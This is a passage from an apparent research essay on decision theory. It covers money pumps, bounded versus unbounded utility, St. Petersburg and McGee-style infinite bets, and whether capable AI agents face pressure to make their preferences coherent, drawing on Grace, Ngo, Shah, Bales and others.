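Hall and Jones find the same tendency in their model of health spending. When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life eventually grows about γ times as fast as consumption. They project that it would be best for the United States to spend more than 30% of its resources on health by the middle of the century, provided that health care continues to lengthen lives. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, health spending would stop rising once that limit was reached. Similarly, a rich agent won't pay much for a safeguard if the agent is already safe or knows the safeguard doesn't work.

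A perfectly coherent agent with the same utility function would also pay $540 to remove a real 1% risk, even to an extortionist who had created the risk, so the payment isn't a mistake by the agent's own standards. Bales points out that people who take advantage of others mostly rely on threats, false information or superior knowledge, and that satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against these.

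An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money by paying to exchange one safeguard for another. Suppose it can use only one of three safeguards, A, B and C, at a time, and its preferences among them are cyclic. Each time it compares its current safeguard with the next, it judges that swapping would remove a 1% risk of losing everything. Three swaps return it to the safeguard it started with. It will pay about $650 for them if it has $1,000, as it did when its felt gain was always 0.01, but only about $5 if it has $100.

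An agent may be exploitable in this way even if the gain it feels can't exceed its shortfall from the utility bound. If it believes it faces a 1% risk of ruin, its expected utility is about 0.01 below the bound, however much money it has. This also applies to the agent on the plateau, which refused to pay more than its surplus for swaps when it had everything it wanted. So an exploiter can charge a rich, nearly satiated agent the most by targeting inconsistencies in its preferences about safety.

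Jones finds that such an agent can still gain from a longer life. In return for infinite consumption alone, his society should accept an extinction risk of 7.1% when γ is 2 and 2.6% when γ is 3. If AI also halved the death rate from other causes, those figures would rise to about 30% and 27%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk, so they don't lose their value as people get richer.

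### Agents that mishandle probabilities

Someone might object to assuming that the agent treats probabilities sensibly, since its cyclic preferences already violate one axiom of expected utility theory.

Experiments give this reply some support. Oechssler and Sofianos asked 119 people to choose among gambles that paid in tokens, each worth a 1% chance of winning €5. One task offered four gambles on a coin toss. One paid 38 tokens whatever happened, and the others paid 52 or 28, 72 or 16, and 84 or 0. The gamble paying 72 or 16 has the highest average, 44 tokens, so everyone should have chosen it, but only 34% did. In a second task, only 17% of the 110 people whose answers were usable chose as predicted, and just 11 of them did so in both tasks. People paid in money in earlier experiments at the same laboratory had made much the same choices. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013)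 had found more encouraging evidence, a statistically significant shift toward risk neutrality when they paid in lottery tickets.

These results make it doubtful that people value chances linearly, so we shouldn't put much trust in exact figures such as 1.0% per swap. But a pump only requires the agent to mind a simple loss, such as getting 37 tokens instead of 38. Someone who takes a certain 38 tokens over a coin toss for 72 or 16 has given up some chance of winning, perhaps because they didn't combine the two stages of the gamble, but that doesn't mean they would take 37 tokens over 38.

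Theories weaker than expected utility also imply that an agent minds a lower chance of the outcome it prefers. *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a British report, describes a method that asks people to trade one risk of death against another. The method requires only "betweenness", which means that if someone prefers X to Y, they rank any gamble between the two below X and above Y. It follows that a higher chance of X is always better. For example, they rank a 60% chance of X (and otherwise Y) above Y. A 30% chance of X is an even gamble between that prospect and Y, so they rank it below the 60% chance.

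An agent that didn't mind a higher chance of ruin would have a more serious problem than cyclic preferences, because anyone could persuade it to gamble away everything for nothing. Suppose, more realistically, that an agent ignores only risks below one in 10,000. An exploiter can then offer swaps that each carry a one in 20,000 risk of ruin, and the agent will treat that risk as zero. After about 14,000 swaps it has an even chance of ruin, which it would never have accepted in a single trade. Surplus money on a utility plateau also seems harmless to lose, but it eventually runs out, whereas the agent will ignore each new small risk no matter how many it has already taken.

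An agent can also go wrong by caring too much about small risks. To illustrate a violation of continuity, Bales imagines an AI that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. The AI would refuse to accept even a tiny risk of that outcome in exchange for a better contract, but an exploiter could try to charge it repeatedly for protection. Bales doubts that this would be easy, because the AI would have to consider whether the exploiter was lying and whether spending the money elsewhere would do more to prevent infinite suffering.

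### Paying in time

A money pump could also take an agent's time. An agent with nothing left to achieve may still enjoy its life. In the basic model of Hall and Jones, lifetime utility is the number of years a person expects to live multiplied by their utility per year. Losing a year therefore lowers lifetime utility more for someone whose years are better. If we treat the model agent's utility as its utility per year, losing a year lowers its lifetime utility by 0.63 at $100 and by almost 1 at $1,000.

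On this model, time and risk are interchangeable. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, a one-in-a-million risk of immediate death (one micromort) lowers expected utility as much as losing 21 minutes of life. A seller could therefore ask a satiated customer for 21 minutes instead of one micromort.

An exploiter who takes up an agent's time doesn't usually shorten its life. A customer who waits 21 minutes in a queue loses only the extra enjoyment those minutes would have brought elsewhere. If the agent is just as content in the queue, or if it expects to exist forever and doesn't mind delay, it loses nothing. Time can also lose its value, as money does. If the agent's lifetime utility is bounded and it has already had nearly as much as it can get, another good year adds almost nothing, so a risk of losing only its future years would matter little to it. To matter more, the risk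 would have to threaten something the agent already counts as achieved, such as the survival of its children or its life's work.

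## Pumps that work only against unbounded utility

In the pumps so far, the agent lost because its preferences were inconsistent, and bounding its utility changed only how much it lost. But an agent with unbounded utility may pay for something it could have kept for free even if its preferences contain no cycle. Some writers conclude that coherence requires bounded utility.

### A lottery better than all its prizes

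Russell's proof uses the St. Petersburg lottery, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and the prize is 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of tosses. The game lasts *n* tosses with probability 1/2ⁿ, so if the prizes are in units of utility, each possible length adds one unit to a ticket's expected utility. The total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite, even though the prize is certain to be finite.

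Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that people who value such lotteries by their expected utility behave much like people who violate the ordinary axioms. Suppose an agent holds a ticket. A seller tells it what the ticket has won, then offers a fresh ticket, with new coin tosses, in exchange for the prize and a $100 fee. The agent accepts, because the prize is always finite and a fresh ticket has infinite expected utility even after the fee. But before it heard the result, it considered its own ticket just as good as a fresh one, and therefore better than a fresh one minus the $100 it has now paid.

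An agent that looks ahead can still be exploited. Suppose the seller will announce the result unless the agent pays $50 for silence. The agent can foresee that if it hears the result, it will end up with a fresh ticket minus $100. It would rather have its own ticket minus $50, so it pays not to hear the result.

Russell and Isaacs say that these preferences violate the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which extends one of Savage's axioms to infinitely many possibilities. Roughly, if an agent would prefer X to Y after learning which possibility is true, whichever it is, it should prefer X to Y now. The ticket holder would prefer a fresh ticket minus $100 to any prize they learned they had won, but doesn't prefer it to the original ticket beforehand.

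A bounded agent can't get into this position. Suppose an agent has no other money and utility *w*/(*w* + 100), and the prizes are $2, $4, $8 and so on. The ticket has an expected utility of about 0.062, the same as $6.57 for certain. If swapping a prize for a fresh ticket costs $1, the agent will swap $2 or $4 but keep $8 or more. These swaps are sensible, since they raise the agent's expected utility to about 0.082.

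An average can't be higher than all the numbers that go into it, so if a lottery's expected utility is finite, at least one possible prize must be at least as good as the lottery. The agent won't pay to swap that prize for the lottery. When utility is bounded, every lottery has a finite expected utility.

Diminishing returns alone do not block these pumps. An agent with logarithmic utility would pay only a modest sum for a ticket with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. But prizes of e², e⁴, e⁸ dollars and so on would be worth 2, 4, 8 units to it, so at the same odds the ticket would have infinite expected utility. The seventh prize would already exceed 10⁵⁵ dollars. As long as utility has no upper limit, there is always some outcome at least twice as good as the last.

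The pump works only if the agent also regards two tickets with the same chances of the same prizes as equally good. Expected utility doesn't supply this assumption. The original ticket and a fresh ticket minus $100 both have infinite expected utility, so comparing the two totals can't determine which is better. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that for St. Petersburg gambles, a coherent agent can't be indifferent among all such equivalent copies.

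Let X be the number of units that a St. Petersburg ticket pays, and toss one more coin. Ticket Y pays 2X on heads and 2 on tails, while ticket Z pays 2 on heads and 2X on tails. Like X, each has a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, and so on. But Y and Z together always pay 2X + 2. An agent that values each ticket separately and treats them all as interchangeable would swap Y and Z for two tickets that each pay X, and lose two units for certain.

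An agent could escape the pump by not treating the tickets as interchangeable. Its preferences would then depend on something besides what it might get and how likely it is to get it, which seems a large concession for the sake of unbounded utility.

Gustafsson's defence of expected utility theory in *Money-Pump Arguments* covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes, so this lottery is not a counterexample to it. But the pump closely resembles his pump for independence. Someone who finds his pump convincing needs a reason to dismiss this one, and the number of prizes doesn't seem to be a very good reason.

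### McGee's infinite series of bets

In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee proposed a different argument using a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) retells it with a shady character called Ivan, who offers the bets to Bill Gates in St. Petersburg. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Bill values every dollar equally, however many he has.

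| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 1 | $9 if it comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it comes on toss 2 | $21 if it comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it comes on toss 3 | $45 if it comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The series continues forever. On each bet, the possible win is $1 more than twice the possible loss. This makes every bet favourable, since a win is half as likely as a loss from the second bet on. But each loss is $1 more than the win on the previous bet. If tails first comes up on the third toss, Bill wins $21 on the third bet and loses $22 on the fourth. He loses $1 overall whichever toss first comes up tails, so Ivan doesn't need to toss the coin.

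The bets' expected gains add up to $2, but Bill is certain to lose $1 if he takes the whole series. If he takes only the first ten, he has a 511/512 chance of losing $1 and a 1/1,024 chance of winning $3,069, and his expected gain is just under $2. Each further bet cancels the previous large win and replaces it with a larger, less likely one, so no large win is left if he takes them all.

Ivan couldn't keep this up against an agent with bounded utility. For each bet to be attractive, the win must be worth more than twice as much utility as the loss, and the loss must outweigh the previous win. Each win must therefore be worth more than twice the one before. If the first is worth a thousandth of the agent's utility range, the eleventh would have to be worth more than the entire range.

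Changing the odds wouldn't help Ivan. A commenter on *Trust in Bayes*, a LessWrong post about McGee's argument, reports McGee's observation that the expected value of an infinite sum equals the sum of the expected values when utilities are bounded. In Ivan's game, bets after the tenth matter only if the coin lands heads nine times running, which has a 1/512 chance. They can therefore lower a bounded agent's expected utility by at most 1/512 of its utility range, and the limit is smaller still for later bets.

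One reply is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. McGee, quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, accepts this but says he would be surprised if rationality depended on our having only finitely many choices to make. That is a fair answer for a theory of ideal rationality, but it gives us little reason to expect that an unbounded agent will actually lose money to someone like Ivan, because the agent is right to accept any finite number of these bets. The lottery-ticket pump needs only one or two choices, but it also needs a lottery with no largest prize and a seller the agent believes can pay.

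Gustafsson replies that foresight protects agents even in an infinite series of offers. In his example, an exploiter keeps offering more money, and the agent can keep what it has by refusing the next offer. If it accepts every offer, it must return the money and pay extra. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, it would foresee accepting all the rest and ending up with a loss, so it should refuse. Rationality therefore can't require it to accept them all. Gustafsson only sketches what the agent should do instead, and grants that it will have to give up some sure benefit.

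That argument works because a refusal ends the series, but in Ivan's game, Bill can refuse one bet and still take the others. Suppose he expects to take every later bet. If he refuses the first, he loses $4 instead of $1 if the first toss is tails, and $1 either way if tails comes later. He therefore does better to accept the first bet, so foresight alone doesn't prevent his loss.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Bill can be perfectly rational and still lose money. If he chooses all his bets at once, he should compare whole patterns of bets. Taking finitely many is better than taking none, which is better than taking all of them, but no choice is best because he could always add another bet. If he must choose one bet at a time, he needs some way to bind himself to stop. Without one, he may lose money even if he reasons correctly. They conclude that Dutch books have "no force whatsoever in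 infinite cases", and they regard requiring utility to be bounded as a last resort.

One infinite trap doesn't depend on unbounded utility. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever else she takes, one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she seems to do better by taking each piece. But if she takes them all, God expels her.

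Bounding utility does not prevent every infinite trap. Eve's utility can easily be bounded, since there is only one apple, but the argument that a bounded agent is safe from Ivan doesn't apply to her. Ivan's coin settles each outcome after finitely many bets, whereas Eve's outcome depends on the entire series of choices.

Arntzenius and colleagues also divide Ivan's bets among an unlimited crowd, so that nobody risks more than $1. Each person can have bounded utility and find their own bet favourable, while the crowd as a whole loses $1 to Ivan. If people who dislike risk want better odds, such as $3 for every $1 risked, Ivan can offer them by making the later bets larger. This seems to show that McGee's puzzle is mainly about infinite sums. But it doesn't show that a single agent with unbounded utility is safe, and a coherent agent should arguably do better than a crowd of strangers who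 can't coordinate.

### Unbounded utility with finite expectations

An agent may also have unbounded utility but believe that very good outcomes are so unlikely that its expected utility is always finite. One commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines an agent that gains one unit of utility for every planet in the universe and thinks the chance of exactly *n* planets is 1/2ⁿ. Its utility has no upper limit, but its expected utility is 2. If it found itself with more than two planets, it would therefore refuse to swap them for a new draw from the same gamble.

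Earlier versions of Savage's theory required bounded utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, gives a general version that drops this requirement and allows distributions with a finite average, such as the normal distribution. So we can't say that the usual axioms force every agent to have bounded utility, unless we also require its preferences to cover lotteries whose expected utility is infinite.

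But the agent's safety then depends on its beliefs. The agent that values planets thinks the chance of there being at least 1,024 of them is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. If a casino credibly promised a 1/1,024 chance of 1,024 planets, the agent would have to reject the promise as almost certainly false. Another commenter objected that beliefs like these require a very strange bias against large numbers. An agent with less extreme beliefs could still have finite expectations, but new evidence might make them no longer finite. An agent with bounded utility doesn't need to restrict its beliefs in this way.

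Arntzenius and colleagues also describe preferences that look reasonable and require unbounded utility. Their Methuselah would give up a certain $1 for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided the extension was long enough. If a dollar is worth a fixed amount to him, a long enough life must be worth a million times as much, and a longer one a trillion times as much. Someone who insists on a bound has to say either that Methuselah is mistaken about what he wants or that, at some tiny probability, he would stop preferring the gamble to the dollar.

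### What a bound costs

An agent with bounded utility that chooses on behalf of others can come into conflict with the people it wants to help. Under the principle of ex ante Pareto, one option is at least as good overall as another if everyone's prospects are at least as good under it. One commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* cites Kosonen (2022) for the claim that bounded utility functions can violate this principle.

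Suppose 100 people can each have 1 unit of welfare for certain, or a single coin toss can give everyone 3 units on heads and nothing on tails. If people care only about their own expected welfare, everyone prefers the toss, which gives each of them 1.5 units on average. But an agent whose utility is *x*/(*x* + 100), where *x* is the group's total welfare, will choose the sure option against everyone's preference, just as it preferred 100 happy lives for certain to an even chance of 300.

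An agent that adds up people's utilities can avoid this if each person's utility is bounded and the number of possible people is limited, because the sum is then bounded too. If there is no limit to how many people there might be, the sum has no limit either, and the agent has to choose between adding people's utilities and having a bound.

Theories without the bound can also have trouble with Pareto principles. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) find that if there may be infinitely many people, the principle that whatever is better for everyone is better overall conflicts with the principle that whatever is sure to turn out better is better. They find that many theories face this problem, including many that don't rank options by expected value. Violating Pareto therefore counts against bounded utility less than it would if the alternatives avoided such problems.

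These drawbacks and Wilkinson's worry about events in ancient Egypt matter mainly to agents with moral aims. An agent that only wants money for itself doesn't have to respect anyone else's prospects. It still has to set its bound somewhere, and a commenter on the same post complained that a bound of practical size looks like indifference to scale, while an enormous bound makes no difference in practice.

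The lottery supports the second half of the complaint. Suppose an agent's utility rises in proportion to the prize up to about a trillion units (2⁴⁰) and is flat after that. The agent values a St. Petersburg ticket at 41 units. It will keep a prize of 64 or more, so a seller can't be sure it will swap. But in 31 of 32 cases the prize will be 32 or less, and the agent will pay to swap it for a fresh ticket.

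### A limit on the total loss

Bounded utility protects an agent most clearly by limiting its loss from any pump to the difference in utility between its best and worst possible outcomes. Agents with unbounded utility have no such limit. In another puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues discuss, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and so on. The man accepts every time and never leaves Hell. His losses grow without limit if each day there is as bad as the last, but if his utility is bounded, their total can't exceed the range of his utility function.

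But the agent's whole utility range covers everything it cares about, and a nearly satiated agent can lose almost all of that utility to a pump that runs until its money is gone, as we saw with the model agent.

The limit also applies only to how far the agent's utility can fall, not to its total losses. If a pump takes 0.03 units of utility per cycle and the agent regains them before the next cycle, a hundred cycles take 3 units in total. That is three times the agent's whole utility range, even though its utility never falls more than 0.03 below its starting level.

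## Whether having less to lose weakens the reason to become coherent

An agent can permanently stop a money pump by changing the preferences that make it possible. Its own reasons to do so depend on how much utility the change would save and how much it would sacrifice. If a pump threatens only a millionth of the agent's utility range, the change may not be worth the trouble, which would weaken the prediction that capable machines will make themselves coherent. But developers and competitors can also pressure an agent to become coherent, whatever it thinks of its own preferences.

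### Grace's force

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and others object that any behaviour maximises some utility function. In his example, a robot that just twitches on the floor maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that coherence permits any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. The effect depends on whether an agent's actual preferences conflict, which an observer may be unable to see. She imagines a couple in each of two parked cars. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off eventually, because its couple have a reason to settle their dispute.

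Her more practical example is a program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will come only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. If the program's actual goal is for its user to have a good membership and keep their money, it has a reason to stop making decisions like these, even though someone could invent a goal that all three decisions serve.

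In Grace's reconstruction of the argument about AI, machines become more coherent only until further coherence isn't worth the effort. She notes that humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that the force of this example depends on how hard it is to become more coherent, which may be very different for a machine.

Her summary for the research group AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists four conditions that an agent would roughly have to meet before it reformed itself. It must be able to detect the incoherence, it must be able to change its own preferences, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough for it to prioritize the problem, and the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent. The summary adds that, for all anyone knows, the pressure to become coherent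 is so weak that it is often irrelevant. A nearly satiated agent may have too little to lose to meet the third condition, even if it meets the others.

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, objected in the comments on Grace's post that he didn't know what it meant to say that an agent has reason to become an expected utility maximiser. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. We could prove theorems about health points in games, and real people do die if they take too much damage, but we still wouldn't know what a person's health points were. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should prioritise patients as if the patients had health points. Ngo agreed that this could help doctors decide whom to treat, but thought the concept would mislead anyone trying to design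 an artificial liver.

Ngo had already argued, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), that the usual axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment and not its behaviour over time. Someone who pays to travel in a circle, like the driver in Omohundro's example, may simply enjoy the trip. They also never return to exactly the same state, since they are older and have new memories. (Ngo later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherent behaviour were useful, but stood by the general argument.)

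We can calculate the model agent's losses only because we have stipulated its preferences. For a real machine, someone would first have to decide which of its internal states count as preferences and how strong those preferences are. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that real agents never have conflicting preferences.

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood his claim, which was only that intelligence doesn't imply caring about anything. Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals, which means having some drive toward something at least sometimes, and strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that the argument makes sense as a reason for an agent with weak goals to develop strong ones. Neither knew how large this effect is. Grace thought it was probably absent in agents with no goals, and might be weak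 except in agents already close to fully goal-directed.

That scale leaves out how much of its goal an agent has already achieved. A single-minded agent may have almost achieved its goal, leaving it little to gain by pursuing that goal more efficiently. The twitching robot is an extreme case. Under the utility function made up to fit its behaviour, it always scores 1, the highest possible value, so it could gain nothing by changing.

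### The most an agent can gain

If an agent's utility is bounded, the most it can gain from any reform is its shortfall, the gap between the upper bound and the expected utility it would have without reforming. An agent with unbounded utility has no such limit. If the model agent will have $1,000 without reforming, its shortfall is about 0.000045, so it should refuse any reform that requires giving up 0.0001 in utility, even one that would make it infinitely rich.

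But the shortfall depends on the agent's present expected utility, which already reflects what it expects to lose if it stays as it is. Suppose the agent has $1,000 and a fixed felt gain of 0.01, and expects an exploiter to lead it through one cycle at its reservation price. The cycle will lower its utility by 0.03, so its expected utility is about 0.97. Reform is therefore worth about 0.03 to it, over 600 times the shortfall calculated from its current wealth alone. So an agent that is nearly satiated today can still have a strong reason to reform if its incoherence is likely to take it far from its bound.

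This can also happen when the exploiter charges only $1 a trade. One cycle lowers the utility of the agent with $1,000 by about 0.0000014, so preventing that cycle alone doesn't justify losing 0.0001 to reform. But 39 cycles would lower its utility by slightly more than 0.0001, so an agent that expects at least that many should reform immediately. If it considers each cycle separately, it will put off reform until it has about $570 left. By then it will have lost about 0.0033 in utility, more than thirty times what it would have lost by reforming at the start.

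### Paying for reform in money or in utility

Suppose reform saves the agent $30 but uses $10 worth of computing time. The agent then ends up with $120 instead of $100, or $1,020 instead of $1,000. The utility gain is about 0.067 in the poorer case and 0.000008 in the richer one, but the agent reforms in both because it prefers more money. As it gets richer, its reasons for and against reforming both grow weaker. Omohundro predicted that a machine would fix its irrationalities if this weren't too expensive. He had costs in resources in mind, and for those costs his prediction applies to rich and poor agents alike.

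The agent's wealth matters more if becoming coherent lowers utility by a fixed amount. The table shows how much utility the agent gains from ending up with $30 more on three of the curves.

| Utility of wealth | Value of $30 more at $100 | Value of $30 more when rich |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−*w*/100), rich at $1,000 | 0.095 | 0.000012 |
| *w*/(*w* + 100), rich at $1,000 | 0.065 | 0.0024 |
| Straight line to $1,000, then flat, rich at $1,200 | 0.030 | 0 |

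If reform lowers utility by 0.0001, all three agents should reform when they have $100, but only the agent on the slower curve should when they are rich. Reform stops being worthwhile once wealth reaches about $790 on the exponential curve and about $5,360 on the slower curve.

On the plateau, the agent should not reform if doing so involves any loss of utility, and it is indifferent if there is no loss. That changes if the agent might need its surplus. With a 1% chance of a $300 bill, the extra $30 is worth 0.0003 in utility to the agent with $1,200, so it should reform even at a loss of 0.0001.

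Some drawbacks of reforming, such as risk, don't shrink as the agent gets richer. Suppose an agent that rewrites its own preferences has a 0.01% chance of making a mistake that wipes out its wealth. That risk lowers the model agent's expected utility by about 0.00006 at $100 and by 0.0001 at $1,000. So the richer agent risks more utility by reforming, even though it has less to gain.

Other losses from becoming coherent do shrink. If Robert, the hospital administrator, spends an afternoon sorting out his priorities, he loses whatever else he could have done for his patients in that time. When nearly all of them are safe, that loss is very small. If he cares about nothing else, what he loses and what he gains by reforming may shrink together, and he may have as good a reason to reform as before.

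Wealth can even strengthen the reason to become coherent, if doing so costs the agent money and makes it safer. If its inconsistent preferences would lead it to accept a 1% risk of losing everything, it will pay hundreds of times as much to remove that risk when it has $1,000 as when it has $100. We might therefore expect a nearly satiated agent to take trouble to be consistent about risks even if it is careless about prices.

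### What reform saves and costs in practice

Bales points out that an agent gains nothing by protecting itself against exploitation that never happens. An exploiter would have to know about the agent's inconsistent preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do it. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs some of the mineral. Bales accepts that events can also lead an agent in circles without anyone's help, but thinks this gives the agent reason to guard only against cycles that are likely to arise naturally.

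If reform costs money, doubts about whether an exploiter will turn up affect rich and poor agents about equally. Suppose reform costs $1 and would save the agent $30 if an exploiter came. On the exponential curve, the agent should pay if the chance of an exploiter coming is above about 2.9%, however much money it has. On the slower curve, the threshold is 2.8% for an agent with $100 and 3.2% for one with $1,000.

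If reform instead lowers utility by 0.0001, the agent with $100 on the exponential curve should reform when the chance that the exploiter will come is above about 0.08%. The agent with $1,000 shouldn't reform even if the exploiter is certain to come, because losing $30 would lower its utility by only 0.000016.

Becoming coherent may also save an agent less than it would have lost to a money pump. An exploiter who finds that the agent's preferences are consistent can turn to threats or lies, which work on coherent agents too.

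Bales notes that the effort of making an AI coherent could instead go into something else, such as making it better at reasoning about financial markets. If the other project would also make money, the earnings given up are a monetary cost of becoming coherent. An agent that can either save $30 by becoming coherent or earn $40 by studying the stock market should study the stock market, whether it is rich or poor.

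Becoming coherent also takes computation. For an agent that distinguishes finely enough between possible states of the world, the work of calculating every option's expected utility grows too fast for any realistic computer. Some researchers argue that behaving as if one had done the calculation is just as hard, because the agent would still have to solve the same problem somehow. Bales thinks it would be an overreaction to conclude that no machine will come close to behaving this way. An agent can divide the world into fewer states, though it then misses some of the world's complexity, or it can use a method that takes less computation and gives roughly the same answers. A rich agent can at least buy more computers and hardly notice the expense.

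The third drawback Bales discusses applies to an AI that is training its successor. Omohundro expected machines to rewrite themselves, but Bales isn't sure they will. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A. The present AI prefers C to A, so it sees the successor as paying for a worse outcome. This assumes that the AI cares which item its successor ends up with.

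That loss can be large for an agent that barely minds losing money. Suppose the model agent has a felt gain of 0.01 and regards the reverse of a swap it wants as an equal loss. When its successor exchanges C for A, the present agent loses 0.01, before counting the price. For an agent with $100, this is slightly less than the 0.011 it would lose in one cycle at $1 a trade. For an agent with $1,000, it is about 7,000 times what the agent would lose in the first cycle. If the felt gain can't exceed the shortfall, the loss is still about 33 times as much. By its present preferences, the richer agent may do better to leave its successor incoherent and let it pay the occasional dollar.

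An agent can also protect itself without becoming fully coherent. One commenter on Grace's post suggested that it might install a simple fix against a particular pump, which would weaken the pressure to go further. One such fix is a rule of never paying more than $1 for a swap. This rule already prevents nearly all of the loss that the agent with $1,000 would suffer in a cycle, so becoming fully coherent would add little.

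Because of such drawbacks, Bales draws a weaker conclusion. He thinks AI will be pushed toward approximating an agent that nobody can exploit, particularly in situations it is likely to encounter and where exploitation is a serious risk. For instance, it might behave coherently in most of its dealings with humans and less coherently elsewhere. This seems right, but what counts as a serious risk depends on how much the loss matters to the agent. People might find it easy to take small sums from a nearly satiated machine, but they would be wrong to infer that it was incompetent or that they could manipulate it when more was at stake.

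A roughly coherent agent won't necessarily become steadily more coherent. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic shows that an agent with incoherent degrees of belief can update them by Bayes's rule, the standard way of learning from evidence, and end up less coherent, depending on the data it sees. The result is about beliefs, not preferences, but a partly reformed agent may have incoherent beliefs as well as incoherent preferences.

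### Apples, dollars and indifference to everything

An agent led through a cycle might not see the result as a loss by its own standards, although we have assumed so far that it does. Grace says in a note that it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. The AI Impacts summary mentions that the creature might instead conclude that losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that were each good.

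We can develop her worry with apples and dollars. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, however many of each it has. On a graph of apples against dollars, the combinations it likes equally form lines, which economists call indifference curves. A coherent agent that moves along one of these lines never reaches a combination it likes more or less. But if this agent is also indifferent between an apple and $2, it has a second set of lines that cross the first, and it can get anywhere on the graph by switching between them.

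For example, if the agent has two apples, it can sell one for $2 and then buy two more at $1 each. It now has three apples, and it was indifferent at every step, which seems to imply that three apples are no better than two. Another round brings it to four. It would be equally willing to make these trades in reverse, selling two apples for $1 each and buying one back for $2.

The same problem affects other goods. If the agent also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth the same as one apple and also the same as two. If everything the agent cares about has a price in dollars, it seems indifferent between all possible outcomes. It would then have no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent, and we could no longer say that a money pump harms it.

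The worry is more pressing for an agent near its utility bound. Suppose the model agent goes through one cycle of three trades, paying $1 and feeling a gain of 0.01 each time. If it adds up its felt gains and subtracts the utility of the money it paid, it appears to have gained about 0.019 if it started with $100 and almost 0.03 if it started with $1,000. If it instead compares where it ended with where it started, it has the same item and $3 less, a loss of 0.011 at $100 and 0.0000014 at $1,000. The felt gains total less than three times the loss at $100, but about 22,000 times the loss at $1,000. An agent that resolved the conflict in favor of its stronger preferences would therefore be far more likely to approve of the cycle if it were rich.

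However, the agent can't remove the inconsistency by deciding not to mind the payments. Even if the swaps were free, it would still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To become transitive, it has to change at least one of these preferences. This gives it some reason to distrust them, and to trust the comparison between having an item and having the same item with $3 less.

The agent with the apples could also become coherent by accepting that it is indifferent to everything, since a constant utility function would represent those preferences. Grace thinks reform will rarely end this way. She expects reformed agents to resemble their former selves, with less internal conflict. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. By the same reasoning, the agent with the apples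 would probably settle on a price between $1 and $2. Her view is plausible, though she offers it only as a hypothesis.

The argument that the agent is already indifferent to everything also relies on transitivity, because it goes from indifference at each step to indifference between the first holding and the last. An incoherent agent's preferences may not be transitive. If offered a direct choice between two apples and four, it may take four. So an agent's preferences can be incoherent about a few items and orderly about everything else, as the model agent's are. We have measured its losses by its consistent preferences about money.

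The agent's preferences may be inconsistent only among A, B and C, but its losses can extend further, because the money it spends on them could have bought other things. A few trades can do only limited harm, though, because the agent never pays a price that would lower its utility by more than the gain it feels from the trade. If that gain is 0.01 per trade, ten trades can lower its utility by at most 0.1.

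The agent could also cap its spending on these trades. With a $50 cap, it can lose at most about 0.24 in utility if it starts with $100, but only about 0.00003 if it starts with $1,000. If full reform would lower its utility by 0.0001, the richer agent does better to keep its circular preferences, even if an exploiter takes the whole $50.

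## Selection by markets, evolution and training

An agent that hardly minds losing $3 has little reason of its own to change its preferences, but it still has $3 less. If the loss makes it more likely to go bankrupt, leave fewer offspring or fail a test, agents like it will become rarer.

### Waste without an exploiter

In a forum exchange about coherence theorems, one participant used *E. coli* to distinguish waste from exploitation. A cell can't sign contracts or choose between trades, so nobody can lead it through a money pump. If it wastes energy, the energy probably escapes as heat, and another organism could capture it only by rebuilding the cell's metabolism. The participant preferred to think of incoherence as a kind of waste, where a system could have had more of one thing without having less of another.

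Another participant replied that evolution pushes *E. coli* to waste less partly because other organisms take advantage of its wastefulness. Exploitation might therefore make a design more coherent over many generations without making any individual more coherent. (The participant admitted that this felt a little like rescuing a favourite theory.)

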